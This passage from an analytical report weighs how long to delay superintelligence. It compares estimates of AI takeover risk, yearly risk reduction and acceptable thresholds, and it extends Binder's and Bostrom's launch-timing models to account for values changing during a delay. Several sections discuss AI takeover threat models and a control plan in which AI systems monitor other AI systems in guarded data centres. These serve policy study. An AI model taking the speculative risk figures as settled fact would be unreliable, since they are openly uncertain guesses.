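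Initial differences in values could also stop mattering because everyone ends up agreeing. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill report that a surprising number of people who read their drafts believed even a global dictator, given good conditions, would work out what makes a future valuable and then pursue it. If so, it hardly matters who controls the launch, provided they keep thinking afterwards.

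Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that today's agreement about values will last. People agree on the value of health and wealth largely because these are useful for almost any purpose. Once technology can supply them without limit, people will have to decide what they want them for. Someone who cares only about pleasure might want minds in undifferentiated bliss, which someone who cares about friendship and achievement would consider almost worthless. Some of today's agreement also results from pressure. The Mormon Church practised polygamy until the federal government pressed it to stop, and in 1890 its president announced a revelation against the practice. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy.

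They also don't take much comfort from past moral progress. Liberal values may have spread because liberal societies prospered, and that advantage could disappear when human labour no longer has any economic value. Many groups won better treatment by protesting and striking, but chickens can't do either, and a company could design digital minds that never complain.

Their central argument against convergence is a dilemma. If there are objective moral truths, they may be so strange that people who learn them won't want to act on them. If there are none, nothing leads people with different starting points to the same answer, even with superintelligent advisers. For example, two people who both became utilitarians could still disagree about which experiences are best.

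The second half of the dilemma is stronger than the first. As an example of how people might ignore moral truth, the paper describes someone who is buying a partner a birthday present and would not want to hear that the money should go elsewhere. But a person with a billion galaxies could buy the present and still have nearly everything left. The paper's reply is that today's billionaires, who already have far more than they need, give away only about 6% of what their wealth might earn in a year. This is weak evidence, as the paper acknowledges. Some of those fortunes may go to charity later, and very few of their owners have spent long on moral reflection.

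Moorhouse and MacAskill think one of two possibilities is likely: either almost nobody with different preferences would converge, or a good share of humans, aliens and AI systems would. They recommend acting mainly as if the second were true, partly because the future is worth much more in that case. They don't discuss what this implies for λ. Suppose the two cases are equally likely. With convergence, F is 19% and only a tenth of a value change persists (λ = 0.1). Without it, F is 1% and the whole change persists (λ = 1). If ε is 1, a 10% worsening of values lowers average F from 10% to 9.855%, a loss of about 1.5%. Simply averaging the two values of λ would give 0.55 and an expected loss of 5.5%. If convergence is what makes the future valuable, then value changes before the launch cause a smaller proportional loss in the case where the future is worth more.

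The exception is a change in willingness to listen. A government that bans open debate after the launch can prevent convergence that would otherwise have happened. So a decline in tolerance for argument may warrant a much higher λ than a decline in generosity that later discussion could correct.

### One fall in power, several possible losses

Elasticity depends on how a society turns power into outcomes. The table uses the earlier fall from 60% to 54%, with λ set to 1, meaning that all of the fall persists.

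| How power turns into outcomes | Fall in F | Elasticity, ε |
|---|---|---|
| Each group uses its own share | 10% | 1 |
| The majority decides everything, and everyone knows the shares in advance | 0% | 0 |
| The majority decides everything, but forecasts of the shares are typically off by 5 points | 19% | 1.9 |
| Groups trade and compromise successfully | slight | near 0 |
| Three separate things must go right, and each becomes 10% less likely | 27% | 2.7 |

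If groups divide up the galaxies and each uses its own as it likes, F falls linearly as groups with good values lose power. Those groups then control 54% of the galaxies instead of 60%, a 10% drop. F also falls by 10% only if the other galaxies are worth nothing. If they are worth half as much as the ones those groups control, F falls from 80% to 77% of its maximum, a loss of less than 4%.

If the majority decides everything, a fall from 60% to 54% in the share of people with good values loses no value, but a further fall to 49% loses all of it. Nobody choosing a launch date can know the later shares exactly, so a majority offers protection only when its margin is large compared with the uncertainty. If the forecast errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points, people with good values keep their majority with a probability of about 98% when the forecast is 60%, and about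 79% when it is 54%. Expected value then falls by 19%, nearly twice as much as when each group uses its own share.

Trade can make the loss much smaller. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine one group that wants a pleasant, free society like a better version of our own, and a smaller group that wants as many happy lives as possible. If the first group takes the Milky Way and the second takes every other galaxy within reach, each gets almost everything it wants. A six-point shift in the balance of power between them would then make little difference to either. Some resources can also serve both groups' goals, since a society can be both blissful and wise. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect superintelligence to help by finding good deals and making contracts that nobody can break.

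Trade works best between groups that want different things. Two religions that each want the whole universe to worship their own god have little to trade. The same goes for groups that all want as many galaxies as possible, each for its own purpose, and great wealth and long reflection may make such groups more common. Moorhouse and MacAskill guess that altruists might be about ten times as common among people with these unlimited wants as in the general population. If altruists were 1% of the population, they might therefore get about 10% of the distant galaxies rather than 1%. But if their numbers fell by a tenth, to 0.9%, their share of the galaxies would also fall by a tenth, to 9%, so ε would still be 1. In this case trade raises F without making it less sensitive to a loss of power. Trade makes F less sensitive only when it brings people with good values close to having everything they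 want.

Bargaining also makes threats possible. Someone who cares nothing about animals could threaten to torture large numbers of them unless people who do care hand over resources. Suppose that the six points of power go to people who spend a tenth of their gain, or 0.6% of all resources, on carrying out such threats. If harm counts as much as an equal amount of good, the loss rises only from 10% to 11%. If harm counts a hundred times as much, the loss is 110%, which makes the future worse than nothing. Moorhouse and MacAskill say they have not looked closely at threats, and that little public writing exists because discussing threats can make them more likely. They also doubt that a legal system could reliably prevent threats. The argument that trade will keep ε low therefore depends on a question that few people have examined.

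### Is a good future a narrow target?

The 27% loss in the table is the result of multiplication. If three things each have a 60% chance of going right, all three do so 21.6% of the time. Lower each chance to 54% and the figure is 15.7%, which is 27% less. With five such things the loss would be 41%. (For small changes the elasticity is simply the number of factors. It comes out at 2.7 rather than 3 here because each loss applies to what the others have left.)

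In Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill give reasons to think the future's value works like this. They describe a society of a hundred billion happy people, free to live as they like, with no war and an unspoiled Earth, and ask what might still be wrong with it. It might mistreat its digital minds, or give them the vote and so hand them control, which would be a disaster if human values have some special importance. It might stay small when a larger population would have been much better. It might ban the most valuable experiences, as most countries now ban most recreational drugs. Its citizens might never notice any of this. On many moral views, one such mistake would lose most of the value the society could have had.

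In their simplest model, the value of a future is the product of several independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average value is about 0.03, even though each factor averages 0.5. One future in a thousand has a value of at least 0.48, which is about fifteen times the average.

The important assumption for delay is that the factors are separate. Suppose that a single faction settles all three questions and always gets them right. If its chance of being in charge falls from 60% to 54%, the chance that all three go right falls by the same amount, and the loss is only 10%. A value change may also affect only one factor. Growing indifference to digital minds might make good treatment of them a tenth less likely without altering population size or the freedom to experiment, and the loss would again be 10%. An elasticity near 3 requires a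 decline that damages several independent decisions at once. A general loss of honesty or competence among leaders might do this, but most changes in public opinion would not.

Moorhouse and MacAskill also argue that most plausible moral views are "fussy", meaning that few likely futures come close to the best on those views. If value grows in proportion to the resources put to good use, a perfect society confined to one star misses nearly all the possible value, because about 20 billion galaxies are within reach. Other views set a low cap on the good humanity can add. Many of these count good and bad separately, so one star system's worth of bad among 10²² well-run stars can cancel half or more of the value. The rest subtract the bad from the good before applying the cap, which makes a great future fairly easy to reach. But on such a view, a million galaxies whose good and bad exactly cancel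 can be no better than extinction, yet close to ideal once one happy solar system is added, which Moorhouse and MacAskill find hard to believe.

Their own conclusion is also counterintuitive, as they accept. If a future is less than half as good as the best feasible one, an even gamble between the best and extinction is better than having that future for certain. On a fussy view, this applies to the happy society of a hundred billion. They add that people do not always have a right to gamble on a better outcome. A reader who is sure that the gamble would be worse has an easygoing view, on which a wide range of governments would produce a nearly ideal future and ε is close to zero unless values become much worse.

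They also consider only moral views that can rank every pair of possible futures and that weigh risks by expected value. They call the first requirement a very substantive assumption. The narrow-target argument doesn't apply to someone who thinks that some futures can't be compared, but that person also can't put a number on F and so can't use a break-even loss.

### When there is little left to lose

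If good futures are such a narrow target, present values may already be on course to miss it. In that case, worse values would miss it too, and the change would reduce the value of the future very little.

The size of the proportional loss depends on why F is low, not on the low F itself. As the previous section showed, F cancels out of the break-even formula, because a poor future is also worth less to save. One person might expect almost every surviving civilisation to be worth about 10% of the best, with a floor of 8 of those 10 points coming from things that nearly any government would provide, such as health and material comfort. Only the other 2 points depend on good values, so a 10% worsening in values removes 0.2 points, or 2% of F, and ε is 0.2. Another person might expect a one-in-ten chance of a nearly perfect future and almost nothing otherwise, with the chance proportional to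 the power of people with good values. The same worsening cuts that chance to 9%, and ε is 1. Both people put F at 10%, but the second should expect to lose five times as much from the same value change.

Another way to reach the floor is for later events to outweigh the starting point. Moorhouse and MacAskill picture moral reflection as at least partly a random walk through possible views. In a pure random walk, a small shift in the starting point moves the average end point by the same amount. But if the walk is long and the target is tiny, walks from either starting point will nearly always miss, so the shift changes the chance of success very little. Someone who believes that reflection scatters people widely and that only a few end points are good should therefore doubt that launch values matter much, unless lock-in cuts the reflection short.

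MacAskill put F below 1% in his 2022 book. He later raised his estimate to close to 10% because of the arguments about convergence and trade, then revised it to between 5% and 10% after studying them more closely. He and Moorhouse think the most likely route to a great future is one in which only some people find the right values, care enough to act on them, and then bargain with everyone else. These people could be as few as one in a million. On this view, it would hardly matter if the share of people with good values fell from 60% to 54%, as long as enough of them still had something to bargain with.

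The main dangers on that route are a concentration of power, which might leave nobody with the right values any say, and rules that let a majority ban whatever a minority most wants to create. Both could get worse during a delay even if most people's beliefs stayed the same. If voters became somewhat more selfish over a decade, but power stayed widely spread and minorities kept their freedom, F might fall only slightly. It could fall much more if one party or company took control of AI development in that time, even if its leaders were no worse than average.

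## What a year of delay is thought to buy, and what people would pay for it

The break-even formula starts from the gain in survival, ΔS, so using it requires an estimate of how much risk a real delay would remove. People who argue about pausing AI often state a figure per year, but some are estimating how many percentage points of existential risk a year of delay removes (the yield), while others are saying how many points they would want removed before agreeing to wait a year (the threshold). Waiting is worthwhile when the yield is higher than the threshold.

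How much a year of delay would reduce the risk is a question of fact, though a very uncertain one. It depends on how fast safety research advances and how much of the danger it can remove. The smallest reduction that would justify the delay depends on what else would be lost by waiting a year, and on moral views such as how much weight to give the people who would die in the meantime. Two people who both expect a year to reduce the risk by half a percentage point will still disagree about waiting if one requires a reduction of 0.1 points and the other requires 1 point.

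### Two early estimates

GiveWell's *Differential technological development*, a 2015 blog post, describes early thinking at the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker. It examines whether speeding up AI would make human extinction more likely, and the same calculation can be reversed to assess delay. At a 2008 conference in Oxford, the median participant put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 19%, including 5 points from advanced AI. GiveWell spread the other 14 points evenly over the 85 years from 2015 and assumed that safely developed AI would end those other dangers. Each year without AI then adds about 0.16 points of other risk, so a year of delay has to remove at least that much AI risk to make extinction less likely overall.

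GiveWell gave only an example of how much risk a year of delay might remove. If 20 more years of research would halve the risk from AI, from 5% to 2.5%, each year removes 0.125 percentage points on average, and delay does slightly more harm than good. If 15 years were enough, each year would remove about 0.167 points, and delay would do slightly more good than harm. Nobody in 2015 could have known which number of years was closer to the truth. One reader, Brian Tomasik, thought AI was nearly ten times as dangerous as everything else combined, and under that assumption the same model counts against speeding AI up. GiveWell had little confidence in the conference's figures, and suspected that the 5% already reflected guesses about when AI would arrive and how well people would have prepared.

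McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, assumed a much larger reduction in risk, about one percentage point for each further year of research. McAleese guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe. That guess lies between the philosopher Toby Ord's 10% estimate of the risk from AI this century, which allows for a serious effort at safety, and McAleese's own view that the risk might be 90% or more with no such effort.

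McAleese describes two ways to estimate that rate, one from a year's progress and the other from the total time needed to solve the problem. They amount to a single guess, since removing 50 points at one point a year takes 50 years. McAleese calls the figures very uncertain, but argues that they only need to be right to within a factor of ten, because existential risks differ from one another by far more.

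McAleese's guess at how much a year of delay would reduce AI risk is accurate enough to compare with the risks from asteroids, supervolcanoes, nuclear war and climate change. On Ord's estimates, these add only about 0.003 percentage points of risk a year, roughly 1/300 of the assumed reduction, and McAleese infers that humanity could wait a thousand years without much danger from them. A comparison with engineered pandemics and other new technologies needs a more accurate guess, because McAleese puts their combined risk this century at about 8%, or 0.08 points a year if spread evenly. If a year of delay reduced AI risk by only a tenth as much as McAleese guesses, delay would barely break even.

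The risk from new technologies probably won't be spread evenly over time either. It might jump in the year when a small group first becomes able to make a deadly virus, and a delay that runs past that year would add far more risk than one that ends before it. McAleese therefore doubts that waiting centuries would be wise, though waiting an extra year might be.

### Could a few years halve the risk?

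Some of the highest recent estimates come from the comments on a LessWrong post, Grace's *Winning the power to lose* (2025). Grace compares people who want to speed AI up to a dog that slips its lead and runs into the road. The dog has got its way, but whether it is better off depends on the traffic. She argues that both sides want to stay alive and have a good future, so what matters is who is right about the danger. She therefore takes the dispute to be mainly about how much delay would reduce the risk. Matthew Barnett, whose criticism of the standard case for delay was discussed earlier, replied that his disagreements with other people are often about values too, which makes them partly about how much people would give up for that reduction.

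Ryan Greenblatt, another commenter, argued that a well-timed pause or slowdown of five years or less could halve the existential risk from AI, and perhaps do better. He also made a separate case for a two-year pause, which he thought would cut the risk of an AI takeover by a half or perhaps a third. He puts that risk at about 30% if people build AI powerful enough to transform the world. On those figures the five-year pause removes 15 points, or 3 a year, and the two-year pause removes 10 to 15, or 5 to 7.5 a year. (The conversion is rough, because the risk may be higher than 30% in the situations where he would want a pause.)

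His argument depends on when the pause happens. Once AI systems can do all the research that improves AI, he thinks they might go from roughly human ability to far beyond it in less than a year, and possibly less than four months. That would leave safety researchers very little time to work with systems capable enough to help and similar enough to their successors for the lessons to carry over. He guesses that about 7% of the effort in those months would go to safety. If researchers had two extra years and 70% of the effort went to safety, they would have about ten times as long and ten times the share, so they could do about a hundred times as much safety work.

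Seen that way, halving the risk is a fairly modest claim. If a hundredfold increase in work only halves the risk, each doubling of the work removes only about a tenth of the remaining risk. The assumption that progress will be so fast is bolder. Greenblatt would slow development only enough to make this stage last at least two and a half years, and he sees no need for a slowdown if it would last much longer than that anyway. A year's delay therefore doesn't always remove the same amount of risk. A year spent waiting before AI can do this research might remove much less risk than a year spent at that stage, and multiplying his figure by ten would not give a reliable estimate of the benefit of a decade's delay.

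Barnett puts the chance that AI directly causes human extinction within 30 years at about 4%, and doubts that a one-year pause would meaningfully lower it. Later in the thread he extended this doubt to long and well-timed delays, but acknowledged that he had said little there to justify it. A forum essay, *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, explains a similar doubt in more detail. Planes, cars, lifts and anaesthetics became safer because people used them widely, saw what went wrong and fixed the next version. The essay argues that AI is improving in the same way, with newer models better at doing what users want, and that a pause would mostly interrupt this process.

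The historical pattern is real, but in each of these cases people survived the failures and could learn from them. After a plane crash, people can investigate and change the next design, but a successful AI takeover might leave nobody able to do that. Greenblatt's pause would stop only the growth of general ability, so people could keep using existing systems and finding their faults. And if AI went from human level to far beyond it within months, nobody would have time to learn from use at each stage, with or without a pause. The essay's argument is stronger against halting all AI work for decades.

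Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, likewise thinks the yield depends on what people are allowed to do during a delay. (He works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity.) A ban on all AI research would also stop much of the safety research that the extra time is for, including research done by AI systems themselves. He prefers a series of checkpoints, where developers can move to the next level of ability once they meet its safety standard. He doesn't estimate a yield directly, but he thinks it would be "quite easy" to remove between 0.1 and 1 percentage points of risk a year if the risk starts out moderately high, at least for some years, though maybe not for decades.

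The AI Futures Project's plan to postpone superintelligence from 2030 to 2040 also relies on AI doing the research. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes developers stopping in the mid-2030s at systems about as able as the best human experts. They would keep these systems in guarded data centres, monitored by other AI systems, and set billions of them to work on safety and other problems. The post mentions tens of billions of researcher-years. McAleese had human researchers in mind, and there were few in 2022, so a year in this plan could contain vastly more research than a year in McAleese's estimate.

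Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, still puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% if governments follow the plan (*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, interview, August 2026). Calculating how much risk the plan removes per year of delay also requires an estimate of the risk without it. If that were 25%, the plan would remove 1 percentage point per year of delay, and if it were 50%, 3.5 points. Some of that reduction would come from the guards and inspections rather than the extra time.

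A year of delay could also increase risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* that speeding up all technology usually makes an eventual catastrophe less likely, partly because it shortens the dangerous period and partly because a richer civilisation will give up more income for safety. Their argument counts against slowing everything down, but it applies less clearly to delaying only the most capable AI while safety research and the rest of the economy continue. Such a delay would still forgo the growth that AI could bring.

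These figures are estimates. Measuring them would require launching superintelligence many times, with and without a delay, and counting the disasters. They are still useful for finding where people disagree. Greenblatt puts the chance that AI causes human extinction within 30 years at about 6%, close to Barnett's 4%. They disagree instead about how bad a takeover would be if people survived it, how much a delay would help, and how much would be lost by delaying a year.

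### Prices from 0.002 points to 1

Logan Riggs began the discussion under Grace's post of how much risk reduction would justify a delay. He reasoned that about 1% of the world's people die each year, so if AI would soon prevent most of those deaths, a one-year delay would mean the deaths of about 1% of everyone alive. Because a catastrophe would kill everyone, the delay would have to reduce the risk by at least one percentage point to be worthwhile. He added that someone who cared mostly about their young children would accept a year's delay for a reduction of 0.1 points, or perhaps 0.02, because children are much less likely to die in any given year. Michael Dickens pointed out that the one-point threshold holds only for someone who gives no weight to people not yet born, and Riggs agreed.

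Carlsmith uses more exact figures to calculate a similar threshold for the risk reduction that would justify a year's delay. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, which gives 0.75 percentage points. For someone concerned with humanity's whole future, he replaces the yearly death rate with the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI, called the background hazard, h, in this report. He puts this at 0.1%, or roughly 10% over a century, which lowers the threshold to 0.1 points. Both thresholds assume that safe superintelligence would remove these dangers completely, and he doubts that it would do so at once. A smaller reduction would justify waiting if the first years of superintelligence were still dangerous, but a larger one would be needed if bioweapons became easier to make during the delay.

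All things considered, Greenblatt also thought a year of delay would be worthwhile if it cut existential risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. But he said this threshold would fall to 0.002 points if the only harm from delay were the deaths of people now alive. About 0.7% of people die each year, so the lower threshold implies that he regards an existential catastrophe as about 350 times as bad as the death of everyone alive today. Bostrom's 2003 figure, one point for ten million years of delay, implies a threshold thousands of times lower still.

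A commenter posting as habryka objected that 0.1 points was far too high. Habryka thought no government would accept a 0.1% risk of extinction to get advanced AI a year sooner, and that a figure society would endorse was probably nearer 0.01 points. Barnett, by contrast, thought the common-sense figure was nearer 1 point than 0.1.

| Source of the price | Points per year | Cost that it covers |
|---|---|---|
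| Riggs, under Grace's post | 1 | Deaths of people now alive |
| Carlsmith, for people now alive | 0.75 | The same deaths |
| Carlsmith, for humanity as a whole | 0.1 | Existential risks other than AI |
| Greenblatt, all things considered | 0.1 | Deaths and the risk of social disruption |
| habryka's guess for society | 0.01 | A year without the benefits of AI |
| Greenblatt, for deaths alone | 0.002 | Deaths, weighed against the whole future |

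The risk reductions people would require to accept a year of delay differ by a factor of 500, mostly because the estimates cover different costs or give different weight to future people. Greenblatt at first seemed to require a reduction ten times as large as habryka did. Once they set disruption aside, Greenblatt's figure was 0.002, a fifth of habryka's guess for society.

Barnett cited people's spending to support his reading of common sense. He argued that societies spend enormous sums on healthcare and very little on preventing extinction, and that they also run up public debt, save little and have fewer children. Greenblatt answered that this method would also suggest people hardly mind dying of old age, since they spend so little on research into ageing. When he tried the method himself, he took the yearly death rate of Americans in their thirties, about 0.25%, and roughly halved it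 to allow for the greater weight people give to children, which gave about 0.1 points. Barnett replied that much of ordinary medicine, and even campaigns against smoking, is in effect spending against ageing, and Greenblatt partly conceded the point.

Spending is poor evidence of how much delay people would accept to reduce risk, because it also depends on what they believe about the risk. A voter who has never thought about AI risk will not pay to reduce it, however much they would hate to see humanity end. Low spending on preventing extinction may therefore mean that people think extinction is unlikely, or that nothing can be done about it. Greenblatt also suspected that people favour whatever is already happening. A government might refuse to add 0.1 points of risk to get AI a year sooner, but also refuse to wait an extra year to remove 0.1 points, in which case no single exchange rate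 between risk and delay would describe its choices.

Someone who cares only about people now alive can still favor a pause. Greenblatt guessed that a takeover would be about as bad for these people as 60% of them dying, since some might survive it, and that a year's delay would be about as bad as 0.5% of them dying. A year's delay would then be justified if it cut the takeover risk by a fortieth, which is 0.75 percentage points if the risk is 30%. This matches Carlsmith's figure for people now alive. At that rate, a two-year pause would need to remove 1.5 points of risk, and Greenblatt expects one to remove at least 10.

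Barnett might reject the longer pause even if he accepted Greenblatt's view of what it achieves. Halving a 4% risk over five years removes 2 percentage points, or 0.4 a year. That is four times the minimum Greenblatt would accept, but less than half of the 1 point a year that Barnett thinks is closer to common sense. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* would support a one-year delay that removed 10 points but not a ten-year delay that removed 1, so the threshold it implies lies somewhere between 0.1 and 10 points a year. Most proposed estimates of how much risk a year of delay removes fall within that range.

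### Paying for the chance of a worse launch

Nearly all of Greenblatt's 0.1 points covers disruption, since deaths account for only 0.002. When habryka objected, Greenblatt explained that he was imagining a world in which at least the United States was already taking strong action against AI risk and had therefore accepted many years of delay. He guessed that each year carries about a 1% chance of an outside shock, such as a nuclear war or a terrible pandemic, after which people might build powerful AI under worse governance. He thought such a shock had a substantial chance of greatly increasing the risk. Once these shocks were included, habryka agreed that 0.1 points made sense.

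Greenblatt doesn't say how much worse the launch would be, but his figures imply an answer. If a 1% yearly chance of a shock accounts for 0.098 points, a shock must add about 10 points of existential risk on average. For example, half of all shocks might add 20 points and the other half none. (The average would be lower if part of the 0.098 is for wars or pandemics that are existential catastrophes in themselves.)

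Carlsmith's figure for humanity as a whole is also 0.1 points, but it covers catastrophes that would themselves end or ruin civilisation. Greenblatt's largely covers disasters that civilisation would survive but that would leave it less able to handle AI. Someone who accepts both figures in full and sees no overlap between them should therefore arrive at a figure close to 0.2 points.

In these discussions, Greenblatt's figure comes closest to quantifying the losses from deterioration during a delay. Others have raised the worry without estimating its size. In 2015 GiveWell noted that people seemed more likely to put safety first in a relatively peaceful and stable world. Astral Codex Ten lists "decreasingly functional politics" among the dangers that grow during a delay, and concludes that the delay should therefore last decades rather than centuries.

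But worse governance is different from worse values. A government at war might keep its ideals and still rush a dangerous system into use because it feared defeat. Its haste would lower the chance of survival, S, whereas value change lowers the future's quality, F. A careful and competent dictatorship might launch AI as safely as a democracy would and still produce a much worse future. Greenblatt's explanation of his 0.1 points does not cover that loss.

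With a 1% chance of a shock each year, about nine decades in ten would pass without one, while a slow decline in values would do some damage in every decade. Greenblatt's figure also depends on governance starting out unusually good, so that a shock is likely to make it worse. Someone who thinks the people now in charge are reckless has less reason to accept the figure, because a shock might replace them with more careful people.

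The break-even formula gives value change a price of its own. Let v be the value-loss rate, the proportional fall in F for each year of delay. A year's wait then breaks even when

ΔS = S × v / (1 − v),

which is very close to S × v when v is small. With S at 70%, as Greenblatt's 30% takeover risk implies, the illustrative loss of 0.2% a year used earlier adds about 0.14 points to the price. His total would rise from 0.1 points to 0.24. For value change to matter as much as everything else in his price, F would have to fall by about 0.14% a year.

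The formula also gives how fast the future's quality would have to fall to cancel each yield. The table expresses this loss as a constant yearly rate and leaves out deaths, shocks and other existential risks.

| Estimate | Fall in AI risk | Points removed per year | Break-even fall in F per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GiveWell's example | 5% to 2.5% in 20 years | 0.125 | 0.13% |
| Greenblatt's halving, applied to Barnett's 4% | 4% to 2% in 5 years | 0.4 | 0.4% |
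| McAleese | 50% to 49% in 1 year | 1 | 2.0% |
| Greenblatt's five-year pause | 30% to 15% in 5 years | 3 | 3.8% |
| Greenblatt's two-year pause | 30% to between 20% and 15% in 2 years | 5 to 7.5 | 6.5% to 9.3% |

If Greenblatt is right about the five-year pause, it would do more harm than good only if values changed enough by launch to reduce the future's quality by more than a sixth. A change that large in five years would probably require something like a coup, or one company gaining control of AI. In GiveWell's example, a loss of 0.13% a year from value change would be enough if delay had no other downside. But the other dangers in the model already cause a loss of 0.16 points a year, more than the 0.125 points that the delay removes, so the delay would be a mistake even if values did not change.

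## The best length of a delay while values are changing

The yearly figures compared above are averages over a whole delay, so they can look favorable even when the final years do more harm than good. Suppose that launching AI today would carry a 20% risk of existential catastrophe, and that safety research lowers the risk by about a tenth each year. The first ten years of delay then remove 12.6 percentage points of risk, the next ten remove 4.7, and the ten after that remove 1.7. A thirty-year delay could therefore be much better than no delay, even if a ten-year delay would be best. Finding the best length requires asking at each point whether one more year would reduce risk enough to justify the expected losses from that year.

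### When safety gains stop covering the danger of waiting

Damon Binder published a short model in 2021 that gives the basic rule. In the model, humanity can launch a superintelligence at any time. A good launch ends all other existential risk, and a bad one ends humanity. Until the launch, every year carries the background hazard, h. The chance of a good outcome after waiting T years is the chance of lasting that long, multiplied by the chance that the launch then goes well:

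e^(−hT) × (1 − P).

The launch risk, P, falls at the safety progress rate, r. Another year of research therefore adds about rP to the chance of a good launch, a proportional gain of rP/(1 − P). The same year lowers the chance of getting that far by a proportion h. As Bostrom summarises the model, the best launch date comes when the two rates are equal:

rP / (1 − P) = h, which gives P = h / (r + h).

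If r is 10% a year and h is 0.1% a year, waiting another year when the launch risk is 20% raises the chance of success from 80% to 82%. That is a relative gain of 2.5%, compared with a 0.1% chance of some other catastrophe during the year. The yearly gain falls to 0.1% after about 30 years, when the launch risk is about 1%. Waiting that long carries a 3% chance of some other catastrophe, but still raises the overall chance of a good outcome from 80% to 96%.

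If the background hazard never falls, launching eventually becomes the best choice, however dangerous AI remains, because never launching would make some other catastrophe certain in the end. Under this rule, the best date also depends on who is deciding. A government that fears nuclear war might care more about its own survival than about humanity's and put the danger of waiting at 1% a year, in which case it would launch at an AI risk of about 9%. Binder worried that sharing safety techniques could backfire in such cases. A technique that cut the AI risk from 15% to 5% might lead that government to launch immediately, when everyone else would be better off waiting until the risk fell to 1%.

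### The best wait for people alive today

In a 2026 paper on superintelligence, Bostrom asks the same question for people who already exist. Each year, aging is a much greater danger to them than extinction. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that medicine developed by a superintelligence would raise that average to about 1,400 by keeping everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. If the only choice were between launching now and never launching, launching would give them longer lives on average unless the risk of everyone dying exceeded 97%.

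They do even better if they can choose when to launch. The table lists some of the best delays in Bostrom's basic model, which counts every year of life equally.

| Yearly fall in launch risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 10% | none | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
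| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |
| 99% | 5.9 months | 9.5 months | 11.9 months | 1.1 years |

Most of the optimal delays last months or single-digit years. Early launch is best when safety research is either very slow or very fast. If the risk falls by only 1% a year, people die during the delay while the risk barely changes. At 99% a year, nearly all the improvement comes within months, so waiting longer adds little. The longest delays are optimal at rates in between, when research reduces the risk fast enough to justify waiting but takes many years to do so.

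Bostrom's result differs from Binder's thirty years almost entirely because the assumed yearly danger is higher. An average of 40 remaining years of life means a 2.5% chance of dying each year, 25 times the background hazard used above. If the starting risk is 20% or more and safety progress is 10% a year, Bostrom's assumptions imply launching AI at a risk of about 19%, compared with 1% under Binder's rule.

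The best delay also depends on other preferences. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, caring 3% less about each successive year lengthens the best delay from 8.1 months to 2.6 years, because life centuries from now then counts for little. If life after the launch is also twice as good as life before it, the best delay drops to zero.

Bostrom then drops the assumption that safety improves at a steady rate. In Phase 1, AGI doesn't exist yet, so researchers have to study weaker systems and guess what will carry over. Phase 2 begins when a system is ready to deploy, and he divides it into four parts. In Phase 2a, researchers can test the real system and use its abilities in their own work, so progress is very rapid for a few weeks or months. Progress is still fast in Phase 2b, which might last about a year. By Phase 2c, researchers have solved the easier problems, and progress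 falls back to roughly its Phase 1 rate for several years. In Phase 2d, only fundamental research remains, and the risk falls very slowly.

In one of his scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years of Phase 2, then 25% a year for one year, 5% a year for five years, and 2% a year after that. The best pause is 3.6 months if the risk starts at 5%, 1.3 years if it starts at 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years if it starts at 80% or more. Each pause ends exactly when the risk begins to fall more slowly, because the benefit of waiting suddenly drops at that point.

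A year of waiting helps most just after AGI arrives, so it can make sense to reach AGI sooner and pause then, a strategy Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Suppose AGI is ten years away, and the risk starts at 20% and falls by 5% a year until then. If people could choose when to build AGI and when to launch it, they would do best to build it immediately and pause for 1.3 years, launching 8.7 years earlier than they otherwise would.

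Near-AGI systems might also change the death rate. If they doubled it, for example by making bioweapons easier to build, the 1.3-year pause for a 20% starting risk would shrink to 6.6 months. If new medicine cut it to that of a healthy 20-year-old before the launch, someone facing an 80% risk should wait 18 years instead of 6.3.

Bostrom also planned to analyse timing from an impersonal standpoint, which counts people not yet born, but he left this for later work that he says might never get done. In *full speed ahead*, the mathematician Haggstrom reads Bostrom's paper as mostly favouring a rush towards superintelligence, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. A later section covers objections to counting only existing people.

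### Adding value change to the launch date

Bostrom lists ways a pause could change values but leaves them out of his calculations. A recession might make people see life as a fight over fixed resources. An exemption for national security might move AI into military hands and make a coup easier. Governments might build a strong control apparatus to enforce the pause and so push the future toward totalitarianism. Binder avoids the issue by treating every good launch as equally good. Forethought argues that attending only to existential risk is justified if likely futures are dichotomous in value. That assumption no longer holds if a safe launch can lead to a future somewhat worse than it might have been.

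The extension that follows is new to this report. Suppose that F, the quality of the future, falls by the same proportion, v, in each year of delay. The expected value of launching after T years is then proportional to

e^(−hT) × (1 − P) × e^(−vT).

The last factor has the same form as the first. A 1% yearly loss of quality therefore affects the best date exactly as much as a 1% yearly chance of extinction would, and waiting pays until

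rP / (1 − P) = h + v.

The risk accepted at launch becomes

P = (h + v) / (r + h + v),

and if the risk today is P₀, the best delay is (1/r) × ln(P₀/P), or zero if today's risk is already lower than P. The table uses the same figures as before: a starting risk of 20%, safety progress of 10% a year and a background hazard of 0.1% a year.

| Yearly fall in F, v | Risk accepted at launch | Best delay | Gain over launching now | Longest delay that beats launching now |
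|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 30 years | 20% | 223 years |
| 0.2% | 2.9% | 19 years | 15% | 74 years |
| 0.5% | 5.7% | 13 years | 9% | 36 years |
| 1% | 9.9% | 7 years | 4% | 17 years |
| 2% | 17.4% | 1.4 years | 0.3% | 2.9 years |
| above 2.4% | 20% | none | none | none |

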